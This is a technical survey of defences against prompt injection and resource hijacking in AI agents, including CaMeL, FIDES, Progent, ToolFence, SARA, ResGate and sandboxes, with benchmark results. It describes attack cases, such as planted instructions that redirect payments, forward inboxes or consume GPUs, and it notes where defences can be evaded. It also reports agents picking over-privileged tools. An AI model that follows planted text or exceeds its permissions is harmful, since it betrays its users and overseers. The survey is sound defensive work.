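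Keeping untrusted text away from an agent's decisions makes the agent less flexible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that anyone can make a general-purpose agent reliably safe with current language models, so they recommend building agents for particular jobs.

### One request through CaMeL

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on Willison's April 2023 proposal to divide an agent's work between two models. A planning model receives the user's request and decides which tools to use, but never reads untrusted content. A quarantined model reads the untrusted content but has no tools.

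Willison (2025) explains an example from the CaMeL paper in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in a file of meeting notes.

1. The planning model, which has only the request, writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program finds the notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and sends it.
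2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores the notes in a variable that the planning model cannot read.
3. The interpreter gives the notes to the quarantined model, which returns a document name and an address. The interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter applies a policy, a small function that looks at the proposed call and its tags and allows or denies it. The address came from the notes, so it counts as untrusted. Unless it is one the user already trusts, the agent has to ask before sending.

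Suppose someone has added a line to the notes telling the agent to install software. The line may change the quarantined model's output, but that model can only return text, and the planning model's program has no step that installs anything. This should also limit denial-of-wallet attacks that rely on repeated tool calls, because planted text cannot add a call to a finished program.

Planted text can still change the values the program uses. In Willison's 2023 design, a line in the notes could have replaced Bob's address with the attacker's, and the agent would have sent the document there. CaMeL added the tags and policies to prevent this. The line could still change the document's name, so that Bob receives the wrong file, although a policy can refuse to send a file to anyone not permitted to read it.

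Many ordinary tasks fail under CaMeL, although the DeepMind team wrote that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) ran it on the benchmark's 97 user tasks with a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and no attacks. CaMeL completed 49 tasks, including 28 of the 40 workspace tasks but only 6 of the 21 Slack tasks. The researchers also tested their own extension of CaMeL. Both versions failed on 22 tasks because the plan did not do what the user wanted, and a better planning model would probably fix some of these failures. Even with no attacks, both versions blocked another 17 tasks as policy violations.

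The team did not run an undefended agent for comparison, so these figures don't show how much of the loss CaMeL caused. Kolluri and colleagues say that CaMeL and similar systems reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30 per cent.

### Six design patterns

CaMeL is an elaborate example of one of the six patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe. Some of the others need much less engineering.

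| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker's text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing, if the text is in the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted content | The details of those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about the attacker's own document |
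| Dual LLM | A planning model handles untrusted values only by name, and a quarantined model reads them | The values themselves |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a full program, as in CaMeL | The values the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request once the model has turned it into a query | The query |

The last pattern is for chatbots whose users may be the attackers, such as a customer who tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. If the system deletes the customer's message before the model writes its reply, the message cannot influence the price in the reply.

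These patterns suit jobs with predictable steps. An agent that sorts bug reports, like Cline's, could have a quarantined model read each report and choose a label from a fixed list. Instructions planted in a report's title could then lead to the wrong label but could not make the agent install a package.

These designs are much less suited to programming. In the safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider for a coding agent, a quarantined model converts outside code and documentation into a strictly formatted list of functions, with names limited to perhaps 30 characters. This conversion would probably remove planted instructions, but it would also remove the explanations and worked examples that programmers read documentation for.

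### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, a technique that computer scientists developed in the 1970s. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out the general theory for agents and built a system called FIDES at Microsoft. Every piece of data carries an integrity label, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists the people allowed to read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, the permitted readers of a summary of both are

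$$\{\text{Ana},\text{Ben},\text{Carla}\}\cap\{\text{Ben},\text{Carla},\text{Dev}\}=\{\text{Ben},\text{Carla}\}$$

If either file is untrusted, so is the summary.

Two basic policies use these labels. The first allows the agent to take an action with serious consequences only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision. The second allows it to send data only to people who are permitted to read it.

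Under the first policy, an ordinary agent that reads one stranger's email can do nothing important for the rest of the session, because its whole prompt now counts as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted results in variables. The planning model can open a variable when it has to, but everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted.

On AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an undefended agent running GPT-4o and, by the researchers' own count, none succeeded against FIDES. AgentDojo's automatic checks recorded three successes against FIDES, but the researchers rejected them after reading the transcripts. Across the tests, their reasons for rejecting such cases included that their policies allowed the action, or that the planted text altered a message without changing what the agent did. The count of zero therefore means that no attack broke the policies, but attacks may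 still have had other effects.

The next table gives the share of user tasks that agents running GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking. The last column is the researchers' own classification of the tasks.

| Environment | No defence | Policies on an ordinary agent | FIDES | Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
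| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

The average completion rate, weighted by number of tasks, falls from about 82 per cent with no defence to about 52 per cent with FIDES. Part of that loss came from GPT-4o mixing up variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, completion in the travel environment rose from 41 to 68 per cent. Both models are now old, and current ones should do better still, but no model can complete a task that the policies forbid.

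Kolluri and colleagues, a largely overlapping Microsoft team, think this comparison is unfair because the undefended agent in such tests acts freely, whereas many real products ask a person to approve each serious action. When the team counted only tasks completed without any approval, an ordinary agent running o3-mini scored 24.3 per cent and FIDES 50.1 per cent. Their own system, Prudentia, scored 59.1 per cent because it gives the planning model the policies so that the model can plan around them. This is a good argument for companies that would otherwise ask for approval of everything, but a weaker one where a product relies on classifiers instead, as Claude Code does in auto mode.

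### Two rules of thumb

Few people who connect an agent to their email will write an information-flow policy, but they can use the quicker test in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025). An agent is dangerous if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way of sending information out, because text planted by an attacker can then make it send them the data. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft.

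People can combine all three without noticing, since MCP encourages them to mix tools from different suppliers. A single tool can also provide all three, as GitHub's official MCP server did by letting an agent read bug reports filed by strangers, read private code and propose changes in public.

The test covers only the theft of data, as Willison (2025) acknowledged in *New prompt injection papers*. An agent can mine cryptocurrency for a stranger without opening a private file. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is broader. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

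- it processes untrusted inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world

If a job requires all three, it needs supervision by a person or some other reliable check. In Meta's example, the developer of an email assistant could let it read only messages from trusted senders, run it in a test environment without real data, or have a person check each draft before it goes out. An agent's capabilities can also change during a session. For example, it might browse the web first and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

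Willison liked the rule but objected to Meta's diagram, which put the label "safe" on the combination of untrusted input and the power to change things. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" means any system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without access to such systems can act only in an isolated environment, such as a tight sandbox. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

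Ayzenberg's reading makes the rule sounder but harder to apply. A developer could easily have counted only two properties in Cline's bug-sorting agent, because the agent could reach a sensitive system only through the shared cache. The rule is also a poor fit for resource hijacking. Every agent that runs on a paid model has access to model usage worth stealing, and the LeechHijack attack stole it without accessing anything that most developers would call sensitive.

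### Checking where a value came from

A policy that keeps all untrusted data out of payments also stops an agent from paying a bill that arrived by email. Two designs from 2026 are meant to allow the real account number and block the planted one.

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) checks only the sensitive details of calls that change something, such as the recipient of a payment. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request, but no untrusted content, and sets a rule for each of these details. Depending on the rule, the value must appear in the request, in content from a source the user named, or in the user's protected records, such as a log of completed payments. Ordinary software records the origin of everything the agent reads and, before each call, looks for the proposed value in the permitted places.

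If the user has asked the agent to follow Alice's email, a value passes if it comes from a message sent from Alice's authenticated address, but not if the message only claims to be from her. ROPE fixes the sources but not the plan, so the agent can still change its plan as it learns more.

The researchers tested ROPE on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which many tasks require the agent to act on details it finds along the way. An undefended agent running GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7 per cent of the tasks when not under attack, and attacks on it succeeded 49.6 per cent of the time. With ROPE, it completed 36.7 per cent and attacks succeeded 0.3 per cent of the time. With three earlier systems that restrict tool calls, it completed between 6.7 and 18.3 per cent. The agent with ROPE completed nearly four-fifths as many tasks as the undefended agent, but GPT-4o-mini is a weak model that failed most of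 the tasks even without a defence.

*SPILLWAY*, by Lim, Chang and Lee (2026), checks where a tool call's target came from, instead of using a model to set rules for each task. Tools usually return structured data, in which details such as an email's sender or a payment's account number have their own fields, while planted instructions tend to sit in free text such as the body of a message. SPILLWAY normally allows a call if its target appears in the user's request or in one of these fields, and refuses it if the target appears only in free text. It also deletes text that looks like an instruction before the agent reads it. A small local model can reconsider some refused calls, but never one whose target was in the deleted text.

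With SPILLWAY in place, no injection using AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded on any of three models in any of the four environments. The defence added less than half a second to each task. SPILLWAY completed more work than ROPE on each of seven sets of tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, and some attacks got past ROPE on three of those sets.

The test conditions favoured SPILLWAY, however. One of its deletion rules targets the exact markers around AgentDojo's standard attack. In a trial without the deletions, the local model approved a payment to the attacker's account when the user asked the agent to pay a bill. Attacks from PISmith, the automated attacker used in the Waterloo experiment, succeeded 0.6 per cent of the time on average, but the researchers replayed them without letting PISmith learn from SPILLWAY's responses. The formal guarantee also covers only attackers who write nothing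 but free text, but anyone who emails the user also fills in a sender field. Lim and colleagues cover that case in a separate stress test.

### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

If a user asks an agent to complete everything due today on a to-do list, no model can write the full plan before it has read the list. A CaMeL program can contain branches, but the planning model has to write them in advance. In AgentDojo's banking environment, many tasks consist of reading a file and following the instructions in it, which is the behaviour these defences are meant to prevent.

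If a task's steps don't depend on untrusted content, the defence can have almost no drawbacks. Kolluri and colleagues tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark in which a browser agent posts a comment or votes for a post on a page that contains attackers' text. Between 15 and 61 per cent of attacks diverted an ordinary agent, depending on the model and the website, but none diverted Prudentia. Prudentia also completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent and never needed a person's approval.

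For tasks that do depend on what the agent reads, FIDES lets the planning model ask a narrow question. If the user wants the agent to schedule any meeting requested in the latest emails, the quarantined model first answers yes or no, and software prevents it from returning anything else. The planning model uses that answer to decide whether to create an event. The quarantined model then puts the date and participants into a fixed form, which goes straight to the calendar. An attacker can invent a meeting this way but cannot turn the request into a payment. The method works when someone can list the possible next steps, which is seldom possible in a long debugging session.

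Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a document. If an email lists ten jobs, the user approves the email once, and the agent then treats it as trusted and does all ten without asking again. This avoids nine interruptions, but the endorsement covers the whole email, so the user has to notice any request slipped into it, like the one for the customer list in the quoted text of the colleague's email. ROPE seems to have the same weakness because it trusts named sources, and an honest sender can quote a stranger.

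Kim and colleagues object more generally that defences of this kind constantly restrict agents and slow them down, although attacks are rare. Their selective check avoids much of this restriction and delay, but it relies on models and so cannot provide the same guarantee.

### Wrong values in a permitted call

An attacker can still misuse the tools on a fixed list. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that has committed to using only two harmless commands, one for finding files and one for moving them. Planted text could make it find confidential files and move them to a public drive.

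Policies on the details of a tool call can stop this by restricting where files may go. They offer much less protection against malicious content. If an agent drafts an email from untrusted notes, planted text can rewrite the message, hide data in invisible characters, or ask the recipient to approve something. Lim and colleagues exclude planted content sent to a legitimate recipient from their guarantee, and Ma and colleagues exclude replies that mislead the user.

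Defenders of the approach can argue that it limits the damage, since an attacker who can alter one email to the user's manager has far less power than one who controls every tool the agent has. But that limit offers little protection when a single short value, such as the name of a software package, determines the outcome. A rule requiring package names to come from the vendor's own documentation would not have stopped the unregistered name in the Clerk case, because it was in the vendor's own file.

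All these systems also trust the user's request. In ResourceHijackBench, the stranger's request arrived in the user's role, so CaMeL's planning model would have written a sound program to train the stranger's model on the company's GPU. Preventing this requires a separate check on who is making the request. CaMeL, FIDES and ROPE trust tool descriptions too, which leaves the planning model exposed to tool poisoning.

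### The work of writing policies

The CaMeL paper describes prompt injection as "not fully solved", partly because users have to write and maintain the policies, and partly because people who are asked for approval too often start agreeing to everything. Willison also doubts that ordinary users will cope with such policies, since he has still not fully mastered Amazon's similar cloud permission system after two decades in application security.

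Someone also has to label the data as trusted or untrusted. In the FIDES tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A company has no list of future attacks, and an attacker can use any field it wrongly labels as trusted.

One reply, from Kolluri and colleagues, is that the two basic policies are enough for most practical cases, including both benchmarks they used. ROPE moves most of the work to the developer, who identifies each tool's sensitive details once and has the list audited. A model then adapts the rules to each request. When Lim and colleagues gave this job to the agent's own model, GPT-4o-mini, instead of the stronger model ROPE's creators had used, more attacks succeeded and the agent completed fewer tasks.

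Software can also find conflicts between a plan and the policies before the agent acts. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warned that features of Python make such advance checks difficult, but Nikolaou and colleagues were still able to check 22 of 28 CaMeL policies in advance. The other six depended on facts available only while the program runs, such as who can currently read a shared file. If a plan violates a policy, their software shows the planning model how, and the model tries again.

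Their method can also enforce rules about a whole plan, such as requiring that every incident ticket the agent opens eventually be resolved or passed on. It caught all seven of the faulty plans they wrote for a security team's agent, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They chose rules that CaMeL cannot easily express, so the result shows what the extension adds but is little evidence of how often agents produce such plans.

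The amount of work also depends on how often the tools change. A company whose agent uses the same email and calendar tools for years can audit them once. A user who keeps adding MCP tools from different suppliers needs someone to classify each new one, and the supplier, who knows the tool best, may be the attacker.

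## The case for authorising each use of a tool or resource

An agent can be used without authorisation even if it never reads a planted instruction. For example, someone with no right to use a company's GPUs can simply ask it to train a model on them. Some researchers therefore want a separate decision, for each use of a tool or resource, about whether the requester may use it in that way. They call this decision authorisation and want ordinary software to enforce it, because planted text may have manipulated the model, or the model may lack information about who is making the request.

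Agent software rarely authorises each tool call by default. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and Stripe's payments toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether the developer permits the values the model puts into a call, such as the amount and recipient of a payment.

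In a test with a simulated shop, LangChain carried out a call that redirected the shop's income to an attacker's account. When Mellafe Zuvic added a gate with a list of verified accounts, the gate refused the same call. The audit did not cover Stripe's own servers, which may make further checks.

### Least privilege and lists of permitted tools

The usual starting point is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task needs. For an agent, the simplest version is an allowlist, a list of permitted tools. For example, an agent that summarises email can be given a tool to read messages but not one to send them.

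*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) compared broad permissions with permissions limited to the task on a few AgentDojo tasks. The narrower permissions reduced the attack success rate by 58 percentage points when the researchers paired the runs and by 33 points when they sampled them independently. The test used one small model and 96 runs, and the researchers wrote the permissions themselves, so it is stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

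Developers cannot rely on the model to apply least privilege by itself. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that agents often choose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do, or switch to it after a temporary failure. Labels showing how much power each tool carries help somewhat. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found that agents that saw such labels were less likely to choose a powerful tool too early. Agents can still ignore a label, so the harness must withhold a tool to prevent them from calling it.

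An allowlist gives little protection when the attacker wants to use a tool already on it. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a particular bill. Planted text from another source supplies a different account. The agent calls the payment tool, as the user wanted, but sends the $100 to that account. In the paper's tests, a filter that chose tools for each task did noticeably worse against attacks of this kind than against attacks that needed an extra tool. With the filter, one model also completed fewer ordinary AgentDojo tasks, down from 66.3 to 48.3 per cent.

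### Progent's rules about values

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes rules that cover the values in a call as well as the tool's name. A rule might let an agent send a Slack message only to Alice. Ordinary software checks every call against the rules and refuses any that no rule allows.

The right values depend on the task, so a language model drafts the rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Suppose the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. The first rules allow only a search for that email. The list includes summarising recent messages and posting the summary to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes allowing the tools for those jobs. Once the agent has found the account name, the rules narrow to that name. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to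 a stranger. If the model that drafts the rules follows this instruction, it will propose allowing the agent to send email.

Progent handles this by treating tighter and looser rules differently. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that policy $P$ allows, a new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only when

$$A(P')\subseteq A(P)$$

A solver, a program that settles logical questions, compares the new policy with the old one. If the new policy would allow even one extra call, it needs approval, either from a person or under a setting chosen in advance. A fooled model can therefore tighten the rules by itself but needs approval to loosen them.

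On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent. Most of the protection came from the first draft of the rules, which the model wrote before the agent had read anything untrusted. With those rules alone, the rate was 2.5 per cent. The solver's guarantee contributed little, because the researchers had set Progent to approve every loosening of the rules automatically, to simulate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules and every loosening, the rate was zero.

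*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that malicious tool results can get Progent's update process to loosen the rules. Refusing every loosening would prevent this, but the agent with the to-do list would then have to stop after finding the email. Asking a person to approve each loosening is less of a burden than it sounds, since only 6 per cent of the updates in the AgentDojo tests loosened the rules.

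Progent did less well in a test by the makers of a rival system. In *AGENTCAP*, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) found that agents using Progent completed 68.0 per cent of AgentDojo tasks when nobody was attacking, while agents using the rival system, which relies on rules written by people, completed 78.4 per cent. Both systems let through about 5 per cent of attacks. Progent's rules often allowed only the values its model had expected, so they blocked legitimate calls with other values.

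Under AgentCap's banking rules, permission to send money covers one payment, expires after 30 seconds and requires the agent to have checked the balance first. *Agenra* (2026) offers a stricter option, in which a reviewer approves one exact message to one exact recipient. A failed attempt to send it still uses up the permit.

### ToolFence and the source of each value

ToolFence handles the changed recipient much as ROPE does, by recording where each sensitive value must come from. Before the agent starts, a language model that is given only the user's request and a vetted list of tools writes a set of permissions. Each permission names a tool, the kind of effect it may have, how many times the agent may use it and the source of its sensitive values. That source can be the user's request or a particular field of a named tool's output. For the bill, the recipient must come from the file the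 user named, so the software blocks a payment to an account taken from anywhere else.

The first set of permissions will sometimes leave out a step the task needs. A separate model then reviews the proposed call and can grant a permission for it. When the agent proposes the call again, the software checks it against that permission.

Li and colleagues tested this on four benchmarks. The results below are for agents running Qwen3-max.

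| Benchmark | Type of attack | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, ToolFence | Ordinary tasks completed, no defence | Ordinary tasks completed, ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Text in tool results | 21.2% | 0.0% | 66.3% | 64.3% |
| ASB | Text in tool results or in the agent's memory | 40.2% | 4.2% | 71.5% | 67.2% |
| MCPTox | Text in tool descriptions | 38.1% | 6.1% | 67.2% | 65.4% |
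| AgentLAB | Text spread over many steps | 76.3% | 29.4% | 62.4% | 61.1% |

Removing ToolFence's check on values from an agent running Llama 3.3 raised the attack success rate on ASB from 5.1 to 24.0 per cent. Removing the reviewer instead left security about the same but reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 44.3 to 35.8 per cent. In a sample of AgentDojo cases, the average run took 6.3 seconds with no defence, 10.3 with ToolFence and 81.7 with CaMeL.

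The AgentLAB result shows the main weakness. The attacks spread their text over several records, so the harmful step looks like a necessary part of the job by the time the agent reaches it. The reviewer sometimes grants a permission that is too broad. It is itself a language model, so an attacker who cannot defeat the fixed checks can try to persuade it.

### What suggests an action and what authorises it

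An agent often needs details from untrusted text to do its job. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The agent has to search to learn the file's identifier, and the same search result might contain a line asking it to send a second copy to an outside address. Both the identifier and the address come from untrusted text, but the identifier fills in a detail of what the user asked for, while the address would add a recipient the user never mentioned.

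The paper's system, SARA, lets text suggest an action without letting it authorise one. It works in four steps:

1. A model turns the user's request into a short contract listing the permitted kinds of action and whom or what they may affect.
2. After each tool result, a second model that does not know the user's task looks for text that proposes an action. It records the action and its values without judging whether the text is malicious.
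3. Once any result has proposed an action, SARA reviews every later call that would change something. The call has to fit the contract, and its values need support from the request or from the results of earlier permitted calls.
4. A value that first arrived as part of a proposed action stays marked. If the outside address later turns up in an ordinary contact list, that does not make it an acceptable recipient.

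SARA cut the attack success rate from between 16 and 33 per cent to at most 0.63 per cent across AgentDojo and AgentDyn with two small commercial models. Without an attack, it lowered the task completion rate by 6 to 12 percentage points. CaMeL let through fewer attacks than SARA in three of the four comparisons, but lowered task completion by 16 to 40 points. SARA also roughly doubled the number of tokens an agent read on tasks under attack, which matters to deployers concerned about cost.

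These results depend on the judgement of language models, and the researchers do not offer SARA as a formal guarantee. Full review starts only after the second model detects a proposed action, so if that model fails to detect a planted instruction, the resulting call may go ahead without review.

### ResGate and the identity of the requester

Progent, ToolFence and SARA all treat the user's request as the source of authority, so they are vulnerable when the request itself is unsafe. In one ToolFence test, five unauthorised calls passed every check, all from a single task in which the request described the attacker's account as belonging to the user's new landlord. The checks allowed these calls because the recipient came from the user's request.

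ResGate, which Zeng and colleagues built to stop resource hijacking, considers who is making the request. It runs once, before the agent starts.

A small language model first reads the request and fills in a form. The form records whether the request involves a valuable resource, which of the six categories the resource belongs to, what the requester wants it for and the kind of use. The kinds of use are checking a status, consuming, transferring, controlling, copying out, modifying and "other". The model does not decide whether to allow the request, and it is instructed to ignore any claim of permission in the text.

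Fixed code then looks up the resource category and the kind of use in an allowlist. The harness supplies the requester's identity, which it would normally get from a login. If someone in a group chat asks the agent to train a model on its GPUs, the form might record the resource as computing capacity and the use as consumption. The allowlist only permits an unknown person to check the status of that resource, so the code rejects the request. It also rejects a request if the model's answer is unreadable or names a category that isn't on the list. Requests that involve no valuable resource go straight to the agent.

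*SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark for authorisation, likewise keeps the sender's identity separate from the message text. Its harness sets what the sender may read or change, and claiming wider access in a message does not alter those permissions.

Zeng and colleagues used ResourceHijackBench to compare ResGate with safety instructions added to the agent's instruction file and with two existing guard systems for agents, AgentDoG and LlamaFirewall.

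| Defence | Attack success rate | Attack success rate, knowledge resources only | Task success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 87.3% | 90.4% |
| Added instructions | 57.1% | 63.2% | 64.6% |
| AgentDoG | 83.0% | 85.3% | 85.9% |
| LlamaFirewall | 55.1% | 50.3% | 65.4% |
| ResGate | 23.6% | 58.7% | 89.3% |

ResGate clearly did best overall, but the test was easy for it. All the attacks came from an anonymous requester, who had permission only to check a resource's status, and all the legitimate tasks came from an owner, who had permission to do anything. A program that refused every anonymous request without reading it would have stopped all the attacks. The paper describes a trusted record of identity only for ResGate, so the other defences may have had to infer who the requester was from the wording of the request.

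The 23.6 per cent of attacks that got through were therefore the small model's mistakes. Without a defence, 750 attacks had succeeded, and ResGate blocked roughly 540 of them. It missed the rest because the model decided that the request involved no valuable resource or only checked a status. Mistakes were most common with knowledge resources, probably because a question whose answer lies in a private document looks like any other question. LlamaFirewall let through fewer attacks on knowledge resources, but agents using it completed only 42 per cent of the legitimate knowledge tasks.

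ResGate needs a model to read requests because a company whose agent serves the public cannot refuse every stranger. But the test left out the requesters who would be hardest to judge, such as a customer entitled to a limited amount of computing, or an employee who may use the GPUs for work but not for a private project.

The average task success rate fell by only 1.1 points, but success fell much further on tasks that involved contacting or coordinating people, from 95.3 to 78.0 per cent. On tasks with material resources, it rose from 85.3 to 97.3 per cent. A gate that can only refuse requests cannot make an agent more capable, so some of these differences must be due to chance, and the drop in the average is too small to mean much.

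ResGate checks only the opening request, so it cannot catch instructions the agent encounters later. Suppose an authorised employee asks the agent to summarise a web page, and the page contains an instruction to run a stranger's job on the company's GPUs. ResGate's check is complete before the agent opens the page. A deployer would need to combine ResGate with a check on each tool call, such as ToolFence's.

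### Shared supercomputers

Checking identity also doesn't help when the right person is logged in but the agent is no longer doing the task that person gave it. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (Li, 2026) describes this problem on the supercomputers that universities and laboratories share. Researchers there have begun using agents to find out why jobs failed, repair software and submit new jobs. The agent normally works through the researcher's own account.

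Suppose a researcher belongs to projects A and B and asks an agent to find out why a job in project A failed. The agent has to read the job's log, where someone has planted text that leads it to open project B's data or start an unrelated job. The researcher's account has permission for both, so neither the operating system nor the scheduler, which allocates computing time, records anything unusual. Li calls this a "hijacked authorized agent".

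None of the existing controls at these centres records what the user asked the agent to do. The login system identifies the user, file permissions determine what the account may open, and the scheduler counts how much computing time the account has used. Shared storage adds to the difficulty, because text planted in a results file can remain there for weeks before another user's agent reads it.

Li's main proposal is to authorise the agent for its task instead of the whole account, so that an agent working on project A cannot open project B. The scheduler could also limit how much each agent may spend, in case planted text makes it submit jobs repeatedly. Li's position paper reports no measured attack rates, and the planned benchmark, TaskBound, is still in development. The argument holds without them because it depends on what the controls record, not on how often attacks succeed.

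### Who writes the rules

A check on every call works only as well as its rules, and people make mistakes when writing them. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote AgentCap's rules by hand and wrote a program to check them for errors. In a set of customer service rules, the program found that the agent could never delete a customer's record, because one rule required a permission that another prohibited.

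With GPT-4o, 5.1 per cent of AgentDojo attacks still succeeded against AgentCap. Some of these attacks changed only what the agent wrote, which no check on tool calls can prevent. The others exploited values that no rule covered or sources that nobody had labelled as untrusted. With GPT-5.4, no attack succeeded, but the researchers ran each test only once and did not try adaptive attacks.

Progent has a model write the rules, which reduces the labour. Mellafe Zuvic rejects this entirely, because text that corrupts a model's tool call could also corrupt the rule meant to stop it. A complete rejection is too strict for rules drafted only from a trusted request, as Progent's first set is, but the risk is a good reason not to let a model loosen them later. Hand-written code can also fail. An early version of Mellafe Zuvic's gate accepted a payment whose amount was a special value meaning "not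 a number", because the test for amounts above the limit did not catch it.

### Purposes that a request does not reveal

Zeng and colleagues want several questions answered, including what purposes the owner allows and who benefits, but ResGate leaves both unanswered. Its model writes down a purpose, but the code never checks it, so an employee with permission to use the GPUs could train a model for a friend.

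Checking the purpose would not be easy, since the requester or the agent has to state it. AgentCap requires the agent to choose a purpose from a fixed list for every call. A hijacked agent can choose an acceptable one, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao do not treat the choice as evidence of good faith. The requirement only prevents the agent from using a permission granted for one purpose under another. A list of purposes may also be impossible to write for research, where the next step depends on the last result. Li leaves open how a scientist should define the limits of exploratory work.

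Checks on tool calls also don't cover work that the model does itself. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) defines a tool invocation as a request that makes a system outside the model do something, such as read, write or compute. An agent hijacked as in LeechHijack works out the stranger's answer inside the model. A check could block the call that sends the answer back, but the user would already have paid for the tokens.

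Companies cannot always be sure why an employee wants a resource either, and they manage that uncertainty partly with budgets and records. A deployer can do the same by giving each requester a fixed number of GPU hours and logging who asked for each job. An attacker who lied about a job's purpose could then use no more than that requester's allowance, and the owner could start an investigation from the log.

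## The case for running the agent in a sandbox

A check on a tool call happens before the call runs, so it can't control what an installed package's own script does afterwards. Supporters of sandboxes want the operating system to set the limits, because it controls every running program, whatever started it. If planted text leads a model to try to read a password file, the operating system can still block the attempt.

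The Frontier Model Forum also argues for fixed limits that are outside the agent's reasoning and that nobody can override by manipulating what the agent reads. An injection that does little harm in a tight sandbox could leak data or change systems if the agent has broad access to files and stored credentials.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides the risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Training mainly reduces the likelihood, and a sandbox reduces the damage. The possible damage has been growing. Claude now routinely gets enough access to take down one of Anthropic's internal services, which the company would have rejected a year earlier.

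Sandboxes also fill a gap in existing protection. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks on MCP systems by which part of the system could stop them first. It reports that many failures come from weak enforcement where an application turns a model's decisions into actions, while most existing defences concentrate on the tools.

### One build, layer by layer

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to build a project, which means downloading the components the project needs and turning its source code into a working program. One component contains an unwanted program that starts during installation. Without a sandbox, the unwanted program has all the user's permissions, so it can read passwords, alter other projects, send data anywhere and use the processors until someone notices. Each layer of a sandbox removes some of these abilities.

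| Layer | What the unwanted program cannot do | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| File limits | Change files outside the project, or read folders the user has closed | Alter the project, and read whatever the user has left open |
| Process isolation | Interfere with the user's other programs | Start more programs under the same limits |
| Container or virtual machine | Reach the rest of the computer through the agent's other tools | Use everything the user has put inside |
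| Outbound network rules | Contact a server that is not on the list | Contact any server on the list |
| Credentials kept outside | Copy the user's keys | Make requests to which outside software adds the key |
| Quotas | Use more than a set amount of processing, time or money | Use up that amount |

The sandbox's file limits apply to a command and to every process it starts. As Anthropic explains in its guide to Claude Code's sandbox, they hold even if a command does more than its name suggests. An unwanted program that runs during a build can still alter the project, because the build has to write to the project's files. Any malicious code it adds can then run outside the sandbox if the user runs the finished project there, or reach other people if the user publishes it.

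File limits and network rules depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* points out that an agent with open network access could send out any private key it can read, while an agent with open file access could change the system to give itself network access.

Process isolation separates the program from others on the same machine. On Linux, for example, a command in Claude Code's sandbox can't connect directly to a database that the user is running outside it.

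A container or virtual machine can hold the whole agent, whereas Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. Its tools for reading files and fetching web pages run outside that sandbox, as do local MCP servers. A container has its own files and processes but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the host computer. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and Anthropic describes it as the strongest separation.

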